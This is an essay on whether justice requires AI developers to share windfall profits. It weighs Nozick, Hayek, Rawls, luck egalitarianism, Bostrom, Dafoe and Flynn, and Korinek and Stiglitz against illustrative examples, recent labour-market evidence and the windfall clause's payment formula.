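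If nobody needed human labour, a variety of employers would be no help. Someone with no land, savings or saleable skill could then be worse off than if land were open to all and they could grow food on it. If so, the system of property would breach the proviso, and such people would be due compensation. Nozick comes close to this in a footnote on Charles Fourier, who thought society owed people a guaranteed minimum because civilisation had taken away their freedom to gather, graze animals and hunt. Nozick replies that society would owe this only to those who had lost more from civilisation than they gained, if anyone had.

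The compensation would be small. Suppose a worker used to earn $40,000 a year and could live off open land at a standard worth $1,000 a year. The worker is due $1,000 a year, and everyone who owns land or resources shares the duty to pay it, so A owes no more than a mining company with similar holdings. Nozick believed that free markets would not breach the proviso, because this baseline is so low compared with what an economy with private property produces. Even if they would breach it in a world without wages, his theory supports a subsistence income for the displaced workers and no share of the windfall.

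### Results that nobody designed

Hayek argues in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* that only human conduct can be just or unjust, so he does not need to show that A is entitled to anything. A state of affairs can be called just or unjust only if someone is responsible for "bringing it about or allowing it to come about". In a market, each person's income depends on the choices of countless others, none of whom intended or foresaw who would end up with much and who with little. On this view, the distribution may be good or bad, as the weather may be, but it makes no sense to call it unjust.

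Hayek concedes that many market outcomes would be very unjust if someone had deliberately handed them out, and he is not claiming that the rich deserve their wealth. He thinks incomes must depend partly on luck, because people learn from high pay where others need their efforts, whether or not anyone earned that pay by trying hard. He points out that among people who set out to climb Everest, we honour those who got there first rather than those who tried hardest.

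The weak point for A is the word "allowing". Nobody knew whether A, B or C would win, but anyone could have predicted that the owners of the winning system would gain and that many people who live on wages would lose. A legislature that knew this and left the law unchanged would have allowed those gains and losses. *Is Social Justice a Mirage?* (2023), an article on Hayek's critique, argues that a thorough critique has to deal with the claim that injustice can arise when the rules predictably favour some groups over others.

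Hayek replies that no general rules of conduct can produce a chosen distribution. To achieve one, a government would have to tell people what to do, which would give it arbitrary power over them. This is a serious objection to a government that sets everyone's income, but a much weaker one to a tax with a published rate, which leaves people free to decide what to make and buy. Hayek did not object to a guaranteed minimum income paid by the state, outside the market, to people who can't earn enough. He thought it might be in everyone's interest as insurance against extreme misfortune, or even a clear moral duty.

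He does give a good reason to be careful about timing. Rules should apply to an unknown number of future cases, and some rules that look general do not. His example is a rule for everyone whose fingerprints fit a certain formula, which in practice would apply to one person. A special tax on profits above 1% of gross world product would look similar if a legislature passed it the year after A became the only company to qualify. If the legislature passed it while A, B and C were still racing, nobody could say which company it was aimed at.

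Hayek also explains why people find it easier to agree on a rule before they know whom it will favor. In his example, mothers with desperately ill children could never agree whose child a doctor should see first, but before any child is ill they would readily agree on whatever order lets the doctor work most efficiently. Competing developers are in a similar position before the race is decided, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues want them to sign a windfall clause early. The reasoning works less well between developers and workers, who already know whether they are likely to gain or lose.

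Hayek's defence of the market also depends partly on its results. He says people kept market institutions because they found that the institutions improved the prospects of all or most of them. If transformative AI left most people with nothing to sell, that reason would no longer hold unless low prices or a minimum income made up for the lost wages.

One of Hayek's arguments is against claims like the workers'. He writes that nobody can have a moral claim to something that would not exist if others had not risked their resources to create it. But without A, B would have produced the same technology three months later. Hayek could answer that there would be no technology at all if investors in general had refused to take the risk. This is true, but like Scalia's argument in *Trinko*, it supports only a return that makes the risk worth taking. Suppose each company spent $500 billion and had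 an equal chance of winning everything. To make the bet worthwhile, the winner would need to earn $1.5 trillion, which A earns in about seven months, plus something for the risk and the wait.

At the end of the chapter, Hayek says that he has "no basic quarrel" with Rawls, who also rejected choosing particular distributions as just. Both judge the rules and institutions within which people act, though Rawls asks much more of those institutions.

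### Fair bets and fair institutions

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999) uses three examples to explain how procedures relate to fair results. When people share a cake and want equal slices, they can have one person cut it and take the last piece. They know what a fair result is, and the procedure reliably produces it. We also know what the right result of a criminal trial is, which is to convict only the guilty, but no procedure always achieves it. In gambling, nobody can say beforehand who ought to end up with the money. If the bets are fair and voluntary and nobody cheats, any result is fair. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice.

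A race between companies resembles a card game in some ways. A, B and C all chose to enter, and none of them cheated, so B's shareholders have no complaint when A wins. But card players win money only from each other, whereas part of A's profit is money that employers used to pay to the displaced workers, who never chose to take part. A fair contest can justify the result to the other contestants without justifying it to everyone it affects.

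Rawls also thinks that a fair procedure needs a fair setting, which he calls the basic structure. *The Basic Structure as Subject* defines this as the way a society's main institutions fit together, assign rights and duties, and divide the advantages of cooperation. A market can be efficient under many starting distributions of wealth and talent, and each leads to a different result. Accepting the result as just therefore means accepting the starting distribution as just, and that distribution is the product of earlier luck and markets. Rawls wants institutions that keep correcting for these influences, for instance by preventing excessive accumulations of wealth and giving children from all classes a good education.

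This answers part of Nozick's argument about Chamberlain. Rawls says it is a mistake to ask whether each transaction, taken by itself, is just. If the tax rates are public, Chamberlain knows when he signs his contract what he will keep, and no official has to interfere with ticket sales. Nozick could still say that the tax takes what belongs to Chamberlain, but that is a separate argument about ownership.

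Under Rawls's difference principle, once everyone has equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, the better-off may have more only if this benefits the worst-off. Suppose A is based in a country where each of the poorest 100 million people would have $10,000 a year without any of A's profits. The government announces in advance what share of those profits it will take, and divides the money among these people. The larger the share, the less A invests and the less it earns. All the figures are invented.

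| Share taken | A's profit | Left for A's owners | Income of each poor person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.5 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $10,000 |
| 30% | $2.4 trillion | $1.68 trillion | $17,200 |
| 60% | $2 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $22,000 |
| 90% | $0.8 trillion | $0.08 trillion | $17,200 |

Under the difference principle, 60% is the best of these four rates. At 30%, the owners have too much, because the poor would gain if the owners had less. The poor have the same income at 90% as at 30%, but Rawls would think 90% the smaller fault, because a lower rate would then benefit both groups. He calls a scheme of this kind "just throughout, but not the best just arrangement".

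Other distributive standards would lead to different answers. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) turns several of them into mathematical constraints for testing whether an algorithm is fair, and they can also be applied to the table. Sufficientarians want everyone to reach some minimum. If that minimum is $15,000, they can accept any of the rates except 0%. Prioritarians add up everyone's welfare and give extra weight to the worst-off, so their answer depends on how large that weight is. Agreeing that A's profits must meet a distributive standard therefore leaves open how much A should pay.

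Nozick objects that theories like these are about the people who receive goods and leave out the people who produce them. Rawls does leave room for producers, since he says that nobody can judge a distribution apart from what people have done "in good faith in the light of established expectations". If the law let A keep its profits, and A planned accordingly, it could reasonably complain about sudden confiscation. Like Hayek, Rawls gives governments a reason to decide on the rules before anyone has won.

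Some egalitarians think Rawls asks too little of the rich. His principles apply to institutions, so A's owners do nothing unjust if they invest less when taxes rise. But in this example, their choice is the only reason the poor can't have more than $22,000 each. If A worked just as hard at a rate of 90%, it would still earn $2.5 trillion, and each poor person would have $32,500. Rawls's defenders can reply that a legislature has to plan for how people actually behave, and that people may reasonably care about their own interests within fair rules. Both points seem partly right, and they suggest that owners who are willing to keep working for less could voluntarily promise money that a tax could not raise without shrinking the profit.

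### Whose money it is before tax

The claim that a tax takes what belongs to A assumes that A's profit before tax was already A's own. The philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel attack this assumption in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002). They argue that markets depend on government and government depends on taxes. A company's pre-tax earnings therefore depend on a legal system that taxes have to pay for, so they are not a neutral starting point from which every tax departs. The right question is whether the whole system of property rules and taxes is just.

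A's profits depend on courts that enforce its contracts, laws that protect its patents and trade secrets, and limited liability, under which shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If A earns $2 trillion and the government takes 60%, its shareholders may say they have lost $1.2 trillion of their own money. Murphy and Nagel would answer that only the remaining $0.8 trillion was ever theirs, provided the system as a whole is just.

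A follower of Locke or Nozick can reply that the law often protects rights people already had. People depend on the police to keep them safe from assault, but this doesn't mean that their bodies belong to the state. Likewise, the fact that courts protect property doesn't show that they created it. This is a good reply for someone who grows vegetables and eats them, but it is harder to make for A's shareholders, since limited liability and patents exist only because legislatures invented them. Even Hayek writes that nothing remains of ownership if one takes away the rules of conduct that refer to it.

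*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) uses economics to reach a similar conclusion about AI. It treats distribution as part of the system of production and ownership, rather than a correction made after AI has raised output. The same technology can be worth much more or much less to a society depending on who owns it, who controls the data and who has access.

Murphy and Nagel's argument removes an objection to taxing A, but doesn't show that anyone should tax A. A country could agree that property is a legal convention and still choose low taxes because it thinks they make everyone richer. It would also need a distributive standard to say how much A should keep.

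### Winning by three months

A got its windfall because it had the right idea three months before B. Luck egalitarians think it is unjust if some people are worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own, so we might expect them to object to a prize that depends on such a small lead. Rawls similarly thought the most obvious injustice of an unregulated market was that people's shares depend on accidents of birth, talent and fortune that are "arbitrary from a moral point of view".

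The objection applies less to the race than it may seem to. Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher whose work in the early 1980s shaped luck egalitarianism, distinguished between option luck and brute luck. Option luck is how a deliberate gamble, such as a bet on a horse, turns out. Brute luck does not result from such a gamble, as when a meteorite hits someone. B's investors knew B might come second, and they could have bought shares in A as well. Their loss is bad option luck, and most luck egalitarians would not ask A to compensate them.

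The workers are in a different position, because someone who trained as a translator or an accountant long before anyone could have predicted A's technology took no gamble on it. Their loss is mostly brute luck, and it would have been the same if B had won. For a luck egalitarian, then, the injustice lies less in A's three-month lead over B than in the gap between the owners of the technology and the people it replaces. The distinction is less clear for younger workers who chose a career in 2026, after plenty of warnings, but it is hard to call their choice a gamble if every career carried the same risk.

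Dworkin also suggested deciding how much to pay by asking what insurance people would buy if they all had the same money and faced the same risk. Suppose everyone had a 30% chance of losing the value of their labour to AI. Insuring a full salary of $40,000 would cost at least $12,000 a year, which few would want to pay. Insuring a minimum of $15,000 would cost $4,500, which many might think worthwhile. A government could collect the premiums as taxes and pay the benefits to those who lose their work.

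A common reply to luck egalitarians is that luck affects everything. Hard work depends partly on upbringing, as Rawls said, and if luck cancels a claim to income, then perhaps nobody has a claim to any. Hayek adds that a market can't adjust to unforeseen changes unless some rewards and losses depend on accident. These replies work against a policy of removing all the effects of luck, but not against insurance, which leaves luck in place and limits how much people can lose by it.

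Elizabeth Anderson, the philosopher who named luck egalitarianism in 1999, objected more fundamentally that compensating people for bad luck misses the point of equality, which she thought was for people to live together as equals, with nobody dominating anyone else. On her view, a generous payment to the displaced workers would not be enough if they then depended on A's goodwill. A windfall clause covers only money, so it would do little about that dependence.

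### Whether the standard is special to AI

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied Rawls to AI in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Gabriel argues that the basic structure of society consists partly of sociotechnical systems, in which people, institutions and technology work together. Courts, welfare offices and banks increasingly use AI to make or guide decisions, so AI affects how the basic structure distributes rights and opportunities. Gabriel concludes that AI used in these settings must meet the same egalitarian principles as the institutions themselves. Those who deploy it must be able to justify it publicly, and it must support citizens' rights and lead to fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off.

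*Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) raises a difficulty for arguments of this kind. Rawls designed his principles for the basic structure of a society, so researchers can't simply use them to judge individual actions. Gabriel's argument avoids this difficulty in some cases. Software that decides who receives unemployment benefit is part of how a major institution works, whereas an app that recommends films probably isn't. A's systems would be a strong candidate for inclusion in the basic structure. If they did most of an economy's work, most people's incomes would depend on the terms on which A and its customers used them.

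Recent work on AI and distributive justice has mostly been about how systems treat people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a policy can count as efficient if it makes platforms richer without making the people who supply their data poorer. Under Rawls's test, one would instead judge an AI credit model by its effect on the least creditworthy applicant, and a fingerprint scanner by its effect on people whose fingerprints it can no longer read. In a case the book cites, some of these people went without food rations. These questions about access and error don't settle what should happen to the profits, since a company could pass both tests and still earn a windfall.

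Rawls's principles apply to the profits in a different way, through the laws on tax, property and companies. It is less clear that they apply to a windfall clause. *On Rawlsian Contractualism and the Private Law* describes the conventional reading of Rawls, on which private law, including contract law, is outside the basic structure. On that reading, a legislature can use Rawls's theory to decide how to tax A, but the theory can't require A to sign a contract that gives its money away. If the legislature fails to act, the injustice is in its laws, and A could at most help to make up for it.

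This argument supports a distributive standard, but not one that applies only to AI. Railways, banks and electricity networks also shape how a society divides its advantages, so Gabriel's reasoning would include them in the basic structure too. The difference principle applies regardless of where money comes from. If A were an oil company and the rest of the table stayed the same, Rawls would choose the same 60% rate. Anyone who thinks people have a claim on A's profits because they came from AI needs an argument that Rawls does not provide.

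## Reasons for sharing that are particular to AI

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) look for an argument for sharing that is particular to AI, without first choosing a theory of justice. They assume that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities and could do almost all human work, arrives this century. They then ask how this should change the weight people give to values they already hold. One person may think governments should care a lot about economic equality, and another that they should hardly care at all. If AI gives both a reason to care more, they can agree on the direction of a policy while disagreeing about how far it should go.

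A reason to care more about sharing may add to the weight someone gives it, or may only multiply that weight. Multiplying has no effect if the person gives sharing no weight, so a shareholder of A who thinks fair competition is all that matters could be persuaded only by a reason that adds weight.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

Building superintelligence might destroy humanity, so everyone would bear the risk. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If a project to build superintelligence goes badly enough, she dies along with everybody else, so they think fairness entitles her to some of the benefits if it goes well. Under their criterion of universal benefit, everyone alive at the transition to superintelligence, and anyone else it could harm, should get a share.

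This argument adds a reason for sharing that doesn't depend on caring about equality. Most people who think A may keep whatever it earns also think that anyone who endangers others owes them something.

Whoever causes harm is usually liable to pay for it afterwards. If a developer's AI system shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue. But nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, and the damages from a smaller catastrophe could still exceed the developer's assets. Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers would consider compensating people for the risk of harm, especially where nobody could compensate them for the harm itself. A share of the gains if AI goes well would then compensate people for having been exposed to that risk.

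It is less clear why this payment should be a share of A's profits. Suppose A's project had a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, and we value each life at $1 million. A would owe each person $1,000, or about $8.3 trillion in total, which is more than three years of its entire profit. If the chance was one in a million, A would owe each person $1 and could earn the money in little more than a day. The debt depends on how dangerous the project was, which a windfall clause doesn't measure. If B and C ran the same risk as A and then lost the race, they would owe just as much but pay nothing under a windfall clause, because they made no windfall.

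A charge on dangerous development, or compulsory insurance, would fit the argument better, and prevention would fit it better still. By the same invented figures, $1 billion of safety research that halved a 0.1% risk of extinction would be worth about $4 trillion. The girl in the village would also probably rather avoid the risk than receive $1,000 for it, and paying her afterwards doesn't mean she agreed to it. Bostrom and colleagues list safety as a separate criterion, so they don't offer sharing as a substitute for it.

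They also warn that compensation for risk could discourage useful experiments. Innovators usually can't collect all the benefits they create for others. If they had to pay for all the risks they create, they might give up projects that would do more good than harm. A could add that its customers have already gained far more from cheap AI than they lost by bearing the risk. That may be true, but people too poor to buy anything from A bore the risk without this compensation.

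Other industries also put people at risk without asking them. Oil companies contribute to climate change, and laboratories that study dangerous viruses could start a pandemic. Bostrom and colleagues accept this and don't limit their principle to AI. AI is an extreme case because few other products could plausibly kill everyone.

### When sharing becomes cheap

Bostrom and colleagues also argue that generosity becomes easier to justify as the world gets richer. They imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output could give everyone $40,000 a year, plus excellent healthcare and entertainment. The case for a basic income would then be stronger than it is today, when a much smaller one would take a larger share of output and might lead many people to stop working.

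They think that whether an extremely rich state gives 0.1% or nothing could matter enormously, while whether it gives 1% or 10% might matter little. The priority would be to make sure it gives something. They call this criterion epsilon-magnanimity, after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. This is a good argument for a binding promise, because a small guaranteed share may be worth more than a large one that depends on the owners' goodwill.

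But it applies to a world much richer than the one in which a company would first owe money under a windfall clause. By their estimate, world output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on the measure. Giving everyone $40,000 would cost more than two and a half times world output in 2026. At the 2026 level, a profit of 1% of gross world product would come to about $150 per person, compared with about $7,600 in an economy 50 times as large.

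The low cost of sharing strengthens a concern people already have, but it doesn't create a new claim to a share. Bostrom and colleagues describe a planner who cares slightly about animals and allows factory farming while people are poor, but discourages it once they are rich enough. A planner who doesn't care about animals at all would never discourage it, however rich people became.

Their best answer to someone with no such concern is that the person might be mistaken. If A's owners think there is a 5% chance that they owe something to strangers, and paying would cost them almost nothing, they have a good reason to pay, whether they made their money from AI or from oil.

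### Public research and other people's writing

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, point out that AI builds on knowledge that society paid for, often long before today's innovators began their work. They conclude that society should share in the surplus. On this view, the public is like an early investor, who would normally have received shares in return for the money.

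The obvious reply is that every industry uses things the public paid for. Drug companies rely on university biology, and online shops rely on the internet, which Korinek and Stiglitz cite as an example of publicly funded innovation. If these companies repay the public through ordinary taxes, A can do the same, and if those taxes are too low, they are too low for drug companies as well. Governments also often fund basic research so that anyone can use it freely, which Korinek and Stiglitz consider the ideal arrangement where it works, and a company that gets rich from such research has not broken the terms on which it was offered.

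The argument might also justify sending the money to the wrong places. The taxpayers who funded computer science would have a larger claim than the girl in Azerbaijan, and they live mostly in rich countries.

A version of the argument more particular to AI is that language models learn from text written by millions of people, few of whom expected a company to use it this way. A translator's published work may help train the system that later replaces the translator, whereas an oil company doesn't learn its trade from the people it puts out of work.

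Comparing A with human writers helps A's case only a little. Human writers also learn from other people's books without paying every author they have read a share of their income, but none of them reads everything and then competes with all the authors at once. It is harder to say what the text is worth. A's model would be practically the same without any one author's work, which suggests that A owes that author almost nothing, yet there would be no model if everyone's work were missing.

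Whatever the amount, it would go to the people who wrote the text, and someone who never published anything would get nothing. A would also owe the money as a cost of making its product, just as it owes its electricity supplier, even in a year when it made no profit. The argument therefore supports licence fees for authors much better than it supports a windfall clause for humanity.

### Losing income through no fault of one's own

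Korinek and Stiglitz identify two ways innovation changes the distribution of income. First, innovators earn a surplus. Part of this surplus may be economic rent, which is income beyond what was needed to bring about the work or investment. Second, innovation changes wages and prices, which shifts income between people who had no part in the innovation.

They use a simple model to show how workers can lose even though the economy grows:

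Y = F(K, H + M)

Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and equipment, H is human labour and M is machine labour. Adding H and M means that a machine can fully replace a person. If K and total labour both double, so does output.

In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more unit of labour would add to output. When another machine arrives, more labour has to share the same capital, so the wage falls and the return on capital rises. Korinek and Stiglitz show that these two effects cancel out exactly:

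(H + M) × change in wage + K × change in return on capital = 0

The economy gains what the new machine earns. Existing workers also lose income, and the owners of capital gain exactly that amount without having done anything to earn it.

In an invented economy, labour and capital each receive half of output, and quadrupling labour doubles output. The economy has 100 workers who earn $40,000 each. It then adds 300 machines, each able to do the work of one worker. The table leaves out the cost of building them.

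| Who receives the income | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers | $4 million | $2 million |
| Owners of capital | $4 million | $8 million |
| Owners of the machines | $0 | $6 million |
| Total | $8 million | $16 million |

Output doubles, but each of the 100 workers' wages falls by half, to $20,000. The owners gain $10 million and the workers lose $2 million, so the owners could repay the workers in full and still be $8 million ahead. Everyone could be better off, but as Korinek and Stiglitz stress, this doesn't mean that everyone will be. The workers remain worse off until someone transfers the $2 million to them.

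Transfers can also be costly, because taxes may discourage investment. In this example, the owners would still prefer to have the machines as long as they lost less than $5 for every $1 that reached the workers. If transfers cost more than that, no policy could leave both groups better off. Korinek and Stiglitz think workers who expect no compensation act rationally when they oppose a new technology, as the Luddites opposed textile machines.

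They favour taxing rents because this shouldn't deter the work or investment that produces them. But they admit that it can be hard in practice to distinguish a windfall on old equipment from the normal return that persuades people to buy new equipment.

Like Dworkin, Korinek and Stiglitz compare compensation to insurance, but they argue that nobody could have bought this insurance. Workers would have needed the policy before anyone had a clear idea of AI, and an insurer can't easily describe something that nobody has invented. The natural insurers are the innovators, who know more than the workers about what is coming and would have little reason to innovate if they had to hand over all their gains. Taking only part of the gains would discourage them less. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that Bill Gates would have behaved very differently if the government had announced in advance that it would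 take half of his returns above $10 billion.

None of this is specific to AI. Korinek and Stiglitz say that trade with poorer countries affects unskilled workers in rich ones in much the same way. They also discuss improvements in farming around 1900, which made food so cheap that many farmers with loans went bankrupt and couldn't borrow to move to the cities. It would be odd to say that translators have a claim to compensation but that those farmers had none.

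During the industrial revolution, innovators needed skilled workers, so it was in their interest to support public education, and wages eventually rose. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that innovators may no longer have this reason to help once machines are smart enough. A bankrupt farmer could at least hope for factory work, but if no employer needs workers, compensation might have to be permanent.

Even then, the workers in the example have a claim to $2 million, and the argument leaves open who should get the other $8 million. It also doesn't always imply that the AI company should be the one to pay. If capital also grew fourfold, wages would return to $40,000, although the workers' share of output would have dropped from 50% to 12.5%. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land, Korinek and Stiglitz find that wages fall and the owners of that resource end up with the gains.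 A windfall clause signed by A would not redistribute the landowners' gains.

### Evidence on jobs in 2025 and 2026

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. RAISE US is a nonprofit that helps workers move to new careers, and its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

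Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report researchers' findings that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. Since April 2023, the country had lost about 700,000 white-collar jobs, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million. The researchers say the missing workers were mostly never hired, rather than laid off.

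This does not establish that AI caused the gap. A comparison with an old trend reflects everything that has changed since, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This points more towards AI, but those industries may also have hired too many people during the pandemic.

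Studies that compare workers or firms with each other are more informative. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other occupations, while experienced workers were largely unaffected. They controlled for shocks to each firm, so the result can't simply be due to exposed workers being in struggling firms. It could still reflect something else that reduced demand for those jobs, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say only that the evidence is "consistent with" an effect of AI. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, similarly found that graduates from the most exposed college subjects were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first, and earned 13% less, partly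 because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) identified which Danish firms had actually started using AI and compared each firm's employment with its existing trend. By late 2025, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further behind its trend than employment at firms that had not. The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers, which hired less but didn't lay more people off. Industries exposed to AI lost jobs, but AI adoption accounted for only about a quarter of the loss, which is a good reason not to attribute all 1.5 million missing American jobs to AI.

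Broader measures show very little effect of AI on employment. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed how many people they employed, 2.3% said it had increased the number, and 2.0% said it had reduced it. But a business might easily overlook a job it would have created without AI. The Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

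The most likely interpretation is that AI has made it harder for some young people to start an office career, on a scale too small to show up clearly in total employment. This is far from the mass displacement in the example of company A. It also differs from Korinek and Stiglitz's model, in which people lose through lower wages. In both the ADP and the Danish data, employers mainly changed how many people they employed rather than what they paid. Someone who was never hired has no previous salary to compare with and often can't tell whether AI was the reason, so their claim would be very hard to prove.

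### Money and lasting power

O'Keefe and colleagues worry about concentrated political power partly because it could last. If A kept its monopoly, its shareholders could have far more influence than other citizens for a very long time. Korinek and Stiglitz add that rich innovators may use their influence to resist redistribution. That possibility makes every other claim on A's profits less secure, because the people who owe the money could block laws requiring them to pay.

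Rich people in other industries also buy influence, but they have always depended on others. A government with oil wealth can do without taxpayers, but it still needs people to guard the wells. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated surveillance and security could let a regime survive without support from the public or even from wider elites. The regime's members could then take more of the country's output for themselves. If machines also did the work, people couldn't put pressure on the regime by going on strike.

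Before they know who will gain the most power from AI, most people have good reason to want to prevent it from being concentrated in a few hands. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would much rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Bostrom and colleagues therefore want everyone to be guaranteed at least some power or rights.

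Bostrom and colleagues also propose a criterion of continuity, under which the transition should not concentrate or reshuffle wealth and power more than necessary. Limits on reshuffling are harder to defend as fair, because they protect people who are already rich. In a footnote, they acknowledge that if people swapped places at random, those who started out poor would gain on average. They add that people who want to help the poor usually want to reduce inequality rather than have a few poor people change places with the rich.

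Giving away profits does little to solve the problem of power. If A gave away 90% of its $2.5 trillion, it would still have $250 billion a year, about four-fifths of what Nvidia earns at its current rate. It would still decide what its systems do and whom they serve. The gifts might even increase its influence, because the recipients would want A to stay profitable and might hesitate to criticise it. A secure income can make people more independent, but only if A can't stop the payments. The worry about power is therefore mainly a reason to limit what A controls, for example through public oversight of its systems and rules on political spending.

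### Which reasons are special to AI

The table applies the test of whether each reason would still hold if A were an oil company.

| Reason | Who has the claim | What the amount depends on | Would it hold for oil? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared risk | Everyone A put in danger | How large the danger was | Yes, but few industries could kill everyone |
| Cheap sharing | Anyone A could help | How rich the world is | Yes, if oil made the world as rich |
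| Public research | Taxpayers who funded it | How much they contributed | Yes |
| Training text | People who wrote it | What the text is worth | No |
| Lost income | Displaced workers | How much they lost | Yes, though they might find other work |
| Concentrated power | Everyone A could dominate | Money is mostly the wrong remedy | Partly, since oil companies still need people |

Public research, lost income and the low cost of sharing support a general standard of fairness for large fortunes, whether or not they come from AI. AI could cause more people to lose income and lower the cost of sharing, but people who reject these reasons for other fortunes have no new reason to accept them for A's.

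The risk of extinction, the use of people's writing and the possibility of power that no longer depends on other people are more particular to AI, but they are weak reasons for sharing profits. Authors could receive licence fees whether or not A makes a windfall, and concentrated power is a reason to limit control rather than to share profits. The risk of extinction comes closest to justifying a special claim on AI's gains, because nobody could pay compensation afterwards. But it would justify charging a reckless company with small profits more than a careful one with large profits, and a windfall clause does the opposite.

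## How the contribution is calculated

The windfall function, which sets what a signatory owes, could take many forms. O'Keefe and colleagues offered one version in 2020 for others to improve on, and thought it unlikely to be the best possible. They judged it by six criteria:

- Transparency: anyone should be able to work out what a signatory owes and check that it has paid. Clear terms prevent disputes, and courts enforce them more readily.
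- Scale-sensitivity: the amount should depend on the size of the world economy in the year of the profit.
- Adequacy: the payments should be in proportion to the problems that justify the clause.
- Pre-windfall commitment: a signatory should owe small sums before its profits reach the windfall level.
- Incentive alignment: a signatory should always be better off if it earns more.
- Competitiveness: a signatory should still be able to invest and keep up with rivals that haven't signed.

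Some of these criteria conflict. Larger payments do more for displaced workers but leave a signatory less to invest, and early payments make companies less willing to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues still favor early payments because a company that has already paid small sums would struggle to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. The distributor would also gain experience while little money was at stake.

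### The formula

Let p be a company's yearly profit before tax divided by gross world product. The formula works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each higher band of profit. The dollar amounts below use the IMF's projection of gross world product for 2026.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Profit in 2026 dollars | Rate on profit within the band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $126 billion | 0% |
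| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% |

Adding up the bands gives the total payment, T, as a share of gross world product:

- T = 0, if p is at most 0.1%
- T = 0.01 × (p − 0.1%), if p is between 0.1% and 1%
- T = 0.009% + 0.2 × (p − 1%), if p is between 1% and 10%
- T = 1.809% + 0.5 × (p − 10%), if p is above 10%

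The 0.009% and 1.809% are what the company already owes on the lower bands. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a typical Fortune 500 company already gives about 1% of its pre-tax profit to charity, and that 20% is slightly less than the American corporate tax rate of 21%. A smoothly rising rate could replace the bands, but fewer people could follow the calculation.

Company A's profit is 2% of gross world product. It owes nothing on profit up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profit between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% of profit above 1%. This comes to 0.209% of gross world product, or about 10% of its profit. In 2026 that would be $264 billion, enough to give everyone alive about $32, or to pay $15,000 each to 17.6 million displaced workers. Whether this is adequate depends on how many people lose their jobs, which the formula doesn't take into account.

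O'Keefe and colleagues give an example, in 2010 dollars, of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060. They use an OECD forecast of $268 trillion for gross world product that year. The company owes nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, more than Americans gave to charity in 2018.

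The forecast may not allow for advanced AI, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. If AI had doubled the world economy to $536 trillion by 2060, the same $5 trillion would be only 0.93% of it, and the company would owe $44.6 billion, less than a tenth of what it would owe under the forecast. The drop follows from scale-sensitivity, but displaced workers would need just as much help, and the world could more easily afford it.

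### A misreported payment

Under the formula, a company whose profit equals 10% of gross world product would pay 1.81% of gross world product, or about 18% of its profit. In 2026, it would owe about $2.3 trillion on a profit of $12.6 trillion.

*Predistribution over Redistribution*, a critique of the clause by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), mistakenly gives this payment as about 1.81% of the company's profits, a tenth of the correct figure. Because of this error, CIP describes a company that shares less than 2% of its profits among billions of people.

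CIP's main objection, which doesn't depend on this figure, is that the clause takes effect only after wealth has become extremely concentrated. CIP compares a windfall with the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, whose revenue peaked in the 1970s at about 0.4% of world output. If a fifth of that revenue had been profit, Bell's profits would have equalled 0.08% of world output and it would have owed nothing under the formula, yet the government broke it up. CIP expects governments to break up, regulate or nationalise an AI company well before its profits reach 1% of world output.

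That may happen, but Bell is weak evidence for it. As a share of world output, Nvidia's profit at its late 2026 pace is about three times this estimate for Bell, and no government has broken Nvidia up. The comparison does show that the clause would raise nothing from many companies that governments have considered far too powerful.

O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to imagine any company making a profit equal to 10% of gross world product. Even at a 20% profit margin, which they call unusually high, its revenue would have to be half of world output. At Nvidia's 67% margin, revenue of about 15% of world output would be enough. A company still seems unlikely to reach the 50% rate, but less so than in 2020.

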